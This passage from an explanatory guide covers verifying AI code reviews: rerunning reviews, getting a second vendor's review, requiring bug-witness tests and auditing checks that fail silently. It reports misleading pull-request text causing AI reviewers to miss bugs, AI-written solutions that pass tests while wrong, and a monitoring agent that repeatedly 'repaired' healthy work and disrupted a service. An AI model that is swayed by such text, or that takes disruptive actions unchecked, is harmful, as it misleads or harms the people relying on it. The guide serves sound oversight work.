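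The person can also rerun the review without the description. If the reviewer then reports the missing check, the words "No change in behaviour" may have caused it to miss the bug the first time, as other misleading text has done in experiments. One run of each kind can't distinguish this from chance. Suppose the reviewer misses the bug in all five runs with the description and catches it in all five runs without it. If the description made no difference and the five catches were distributed at random among the ten runs, this exact result would occur once in 252 times.

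A review that reports no problem is weaker evidence if the reviewer couldn't see the description. Here the description contains the rule that the change breaks, and without it a reviewer might treat the removal of the ownership check as intentional. Farrag measured an extreme version of this effect. The reviewer caught 98.3% of conflicts with requirements that appeared only in the conversation when it could read the conversation, and 0.2% when it couldn't.

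### Getting a review from a different source

A review by another company's model may catch more than running the first model again. In CyberDual, a reviewer from a second vendor caught about two thirds of the vulnerabilities that a Claude reviewer had missed. A second model from the same company did much worse on the Django patches. Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort rejected only five of the 26 wrong patches that Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort had accepted.

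These results don't show that the vendor makes the difference, because the tasks and models also differed. Many of the Django patches were wrong only by a strict reading of the issue, so every model might reasonably accept them. In the Django study's separate test of two other wrong patches, three Claude models at three effort settings approved the patches in all 18 reviews.

Models from different companies can also share a weakness. In *PROBE*, all the agents reported similar types of bug. Incomplete input handling, such as a missing branch for one kind of input, made up 8% of the agents' findings but 18% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the findings but 10% of the fixes. A colleague who reads the risky lines may therefore add more than a third model would, though this costs much more.

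If the second source reports the missing ownership check and the first still approves, the person should test whether the check is missing rather than settle the disagreement by a vote.

### Requiring a bug witness

A bug witness is a test or input that makes a reported defect visibly occur. The naming comments don't need one, but a claim that customers can read each other's invoices does:

```python
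def test_customer_cannot_download_anothers_invoice():
    alice, bob = make_user(), make_user()
    invoice = make_invoice(owner=bob)
    with pytest.raises(Forbidden):
        download_invoice(alice, invoice.id)
```

The test should fail on the new code and pass on the old code. If it fails on both, the test itself may be wrong, for example because `make_invoice` doesn't save the invoice. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard for tests used to show that an AI-written solution is wrong. Each test must check something the task requires, pass on a known correct solution and fail on the solution in question. Most pull requests don't come with a known correct solution, but in a refactor the old code can serve as one.

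The requirement matters because a reviewer can demonstrate real behaviour and wrongly call it a bug. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch showed a concrete input or a command, along with its result. But 27 of the 232 rejected correct patches, and in 18 of those the reviewer objected to real behaviour that the official fix shares. A person therefore has to check the complaint against the requirements, for example to confirm that one customer shouldn't see another's invoice.

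AI agents can often build a witness, but not reliably. The *WITNESSGYM* benchmark (Qi, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) tested this on 1,300 bugs in six real Java projects. For each case, an AI agent inserted a bug into code that an existing test ran. The researchers kept the case only if the test passed on the original code and exposed the bug in the altered version. They then hid the test and asked other agents to write their own tests.

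The agents received the type of bug and its location, so they didn't have to find the bug themselves. Each had up to three 30-minute attempts. In half the trials, they also received a list of the functions that the hidden test ran. The table shows how often they succeeded on a random sample of 900 cases.

| Agent | Location only | Location and functions |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 70.7% |
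| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1% | 61.8% |
| OpenHands with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.0% | 49.8% |
| OpenCode with GLM-4.7 | 44.2% | 47.6% |
| OpenHands with Devstral 2 | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| OpenCode with Qwen3-Coder | 17.1% | 19.3% |

The bugs most similar to the missing ownership check were conditions that someone had reversed or weakened, so that invalid input could get through. With the list of functions, Codex built a witness for 80% of these bugs when the hidden test ran at most 40 functions, but only 52% when it ran more than 120. The invoice bug should be among the easier ones, since two users and one invoice are enough to trigger it. Newer models would probably do better across the table. The whole evaluation cost about $8,700, or less than a dollar per trial, with six agents each trying the 900 cases both with and without the list of functions.

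Every case contained a real bug, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent produces a convincing witness for a bug that doesn't exist. But it does help with interpreting failure. Let q be the chance that a claim is true before anyone tries to build a witness, and w the chance of building one for a real bug. If false claims never produce a valid witness:

P(real | no witness) = q(1 − w) / [ q(1 − w) + (1 − q) ]

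If q is 50% and w is 68.9% (the average of Codex's two results), the claim still has a 24% chance of being true after the agent fails. That may be low enough to drop a complaint about a misaligned button, but it is far too high to drop one about private invoices.

### Asking for evidence that the change is safe

If no source reports a bug, there is nothing to build a witness for, and no test can prove that the reviewers missed nothing. The person can still ask the reviewer which properties it believes hold after the change and what evidence it has for each. For the invoice change, it might answer:

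| Property | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The PDF is the same as before | Compared the output of both versions |
| An unknown invoice number gives an error | `test_unknown_invoice` |
| Only the owner can download an invoice | "Covered by existing tests" |

The last answer names no test, so the person should check that one first. A list that didn't mention ownership would be just as useful, because the person has already marked the deleted condition as risky.

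The evidence that such a list makes the reviewer more accurate is indirect and mixed. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), a structured form of reasoning raised agents' accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points when they compared patches, answered questions about code and located faults, but none of these tasks is code review. In Liu and Gao's small experiment, deepseek-chat did worse with a checklist of safety conditions because it declared more functions safe. The list is probably useful mainly because a person can check it.

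A person can check an item by breaking the property on purpose and seeing whether a test fails. This is like seeding a defect, but it checks the tests rather than the reviewer. For the second property, the person removes the handling of unknown invoice numbers and runs `test_unknown_invoice`. If the test still passes, a pass is not evidence that the property holds. If it fails, it can detect at least that fault, though perhaps not others.

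For the third property, the person goes to remove the line that enforces ownership and finds there isn't one. This is how the person discovers the bug, which no reviewer mentioned.

A coverage tool, which records the lines that tests run, can also help, but only on the old code, where it would show that no test ran `raise Forbidden()`. The new code no longer has that line, so tests could run every line of `download_invoice` without revealing that the check is missing.

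Passing tests is weak evidence that code should be approved, even on carefully built tasks. Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 AI-written solutions that had passed all the tests of five coding benchmarks, and found that 1,545 of them (34.4%) failed a new test. Language models decided which of the new tests were fair, and many of the tasks were much larger than a typical pull request, so the share in everyday work could be quite different.

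### When a check stops working unnoticed

The checks can fail too, as *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, October 2026) found at a healthcare practice. The study draws on two interviews and six months of project records. A person without formal training in software engineering had used coding agents to build the practice's platform for scheduling, payroll and notes. She couldn't review the code herself. A separate agent reviewed each change in a fresh session, other agents audited wider parts of the system, and models from several companies gave independent advice on difficult decisions.

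When the operator confirmed a problem, an agent fixed it and looked for similar ones elsewhere. Where appropriate, it also added a test, and lessons that she approved went into the instructions for later sessions. The resulting checks covered 69 of 84 items from four outside security references that she had not consulted when creating the checks. This figure measures how many recognised topics the checks addressed, not whether each check worked. The study gives no count of the bugs that the reviewing agents caught, so it can't show how much they added to ordinary tests. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code.

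Several checks gave false reassurance. Monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that they had produced a usable backup. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks return nothing and 76 of the other 80 pass, that method gives a pass rate of 95%, although only 76 of the 100 are known to have passed. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly classified long-running work as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

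The same thing could happen inside a single review. Suppose the invoice reviewer consists of several agents, and the security agent times out. If the final review treats that agent's empty result as "no security problems", the approval looks the same as one from a complete review. A review should therefore list which parts were supposed to run and which finished.

The operator checked her tests by recreating the failures they were meant to catch. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. This is one person's experience with one system, and the study doesn't establish that her methods led to fewer defects.

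### Warning signs and how to check them

The last column of the table shows which checks have some experimental support and which rest only on reasoning. But none of these studies tested whether using the checks on individual approvals helps a person make better decisions about merging.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Check that would settle it | Support for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
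| The review approves a risky change and comments only on names or style | The change has no serious bug | Ask where the new code enforces each deleted condition, then test the answer | Informal trials of direct questions; the question about deletions is only reasoned |
| A comment describes a serious fault, but the verdict is approval | Nothing requires the behaviour in question | Compare the comment with the requirements | Experimental evidence in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* that the problem occurs; the check is only reasoned |
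| The agent never read or ran a risky part | That part was simple, or another check covers it | Run it with an input that it should refuse | An association in CyberDual, from Yang and colleagues |
| A serious claim comes without a witness | The bug is real but hard to trigger | Write a test that fails on the new code and passes on a correct version | Experimental: Qi and colleagues for building witnesses, Yao and colleagues for using them |
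| The only evidence for safety is that all tests pass | The tests do cover the risky behaviour | Break that behaviour and see whether a test fails | Experimental evidence that passing tests can mislead; Ferris and Bonilla describe the check in practice |
| A fresh review gives a different verdict | The reviewer varies between runs | Repeat the review, and require a witness for any new claim | Experiments measured the variation, mostly in small samples |
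| The verdict changes when the description is hidden | Chance, or the description contained a necessary requirement | Run the review several times each way, then test the disputed behaviour | Experiments on misleading text; its use on a single review is only reasoned |
| Two AI reviewers approve a risky change | The change is sound | Have a person read the risky lines before seeing either review | Experimental evidence of shared misses; the reading order is only reasoned |
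| One part of the review returns nothing | It ran and found no problem | Confirm that it ran, then give it a known bug | The case study by Ferris and Bonilla; no experiment |
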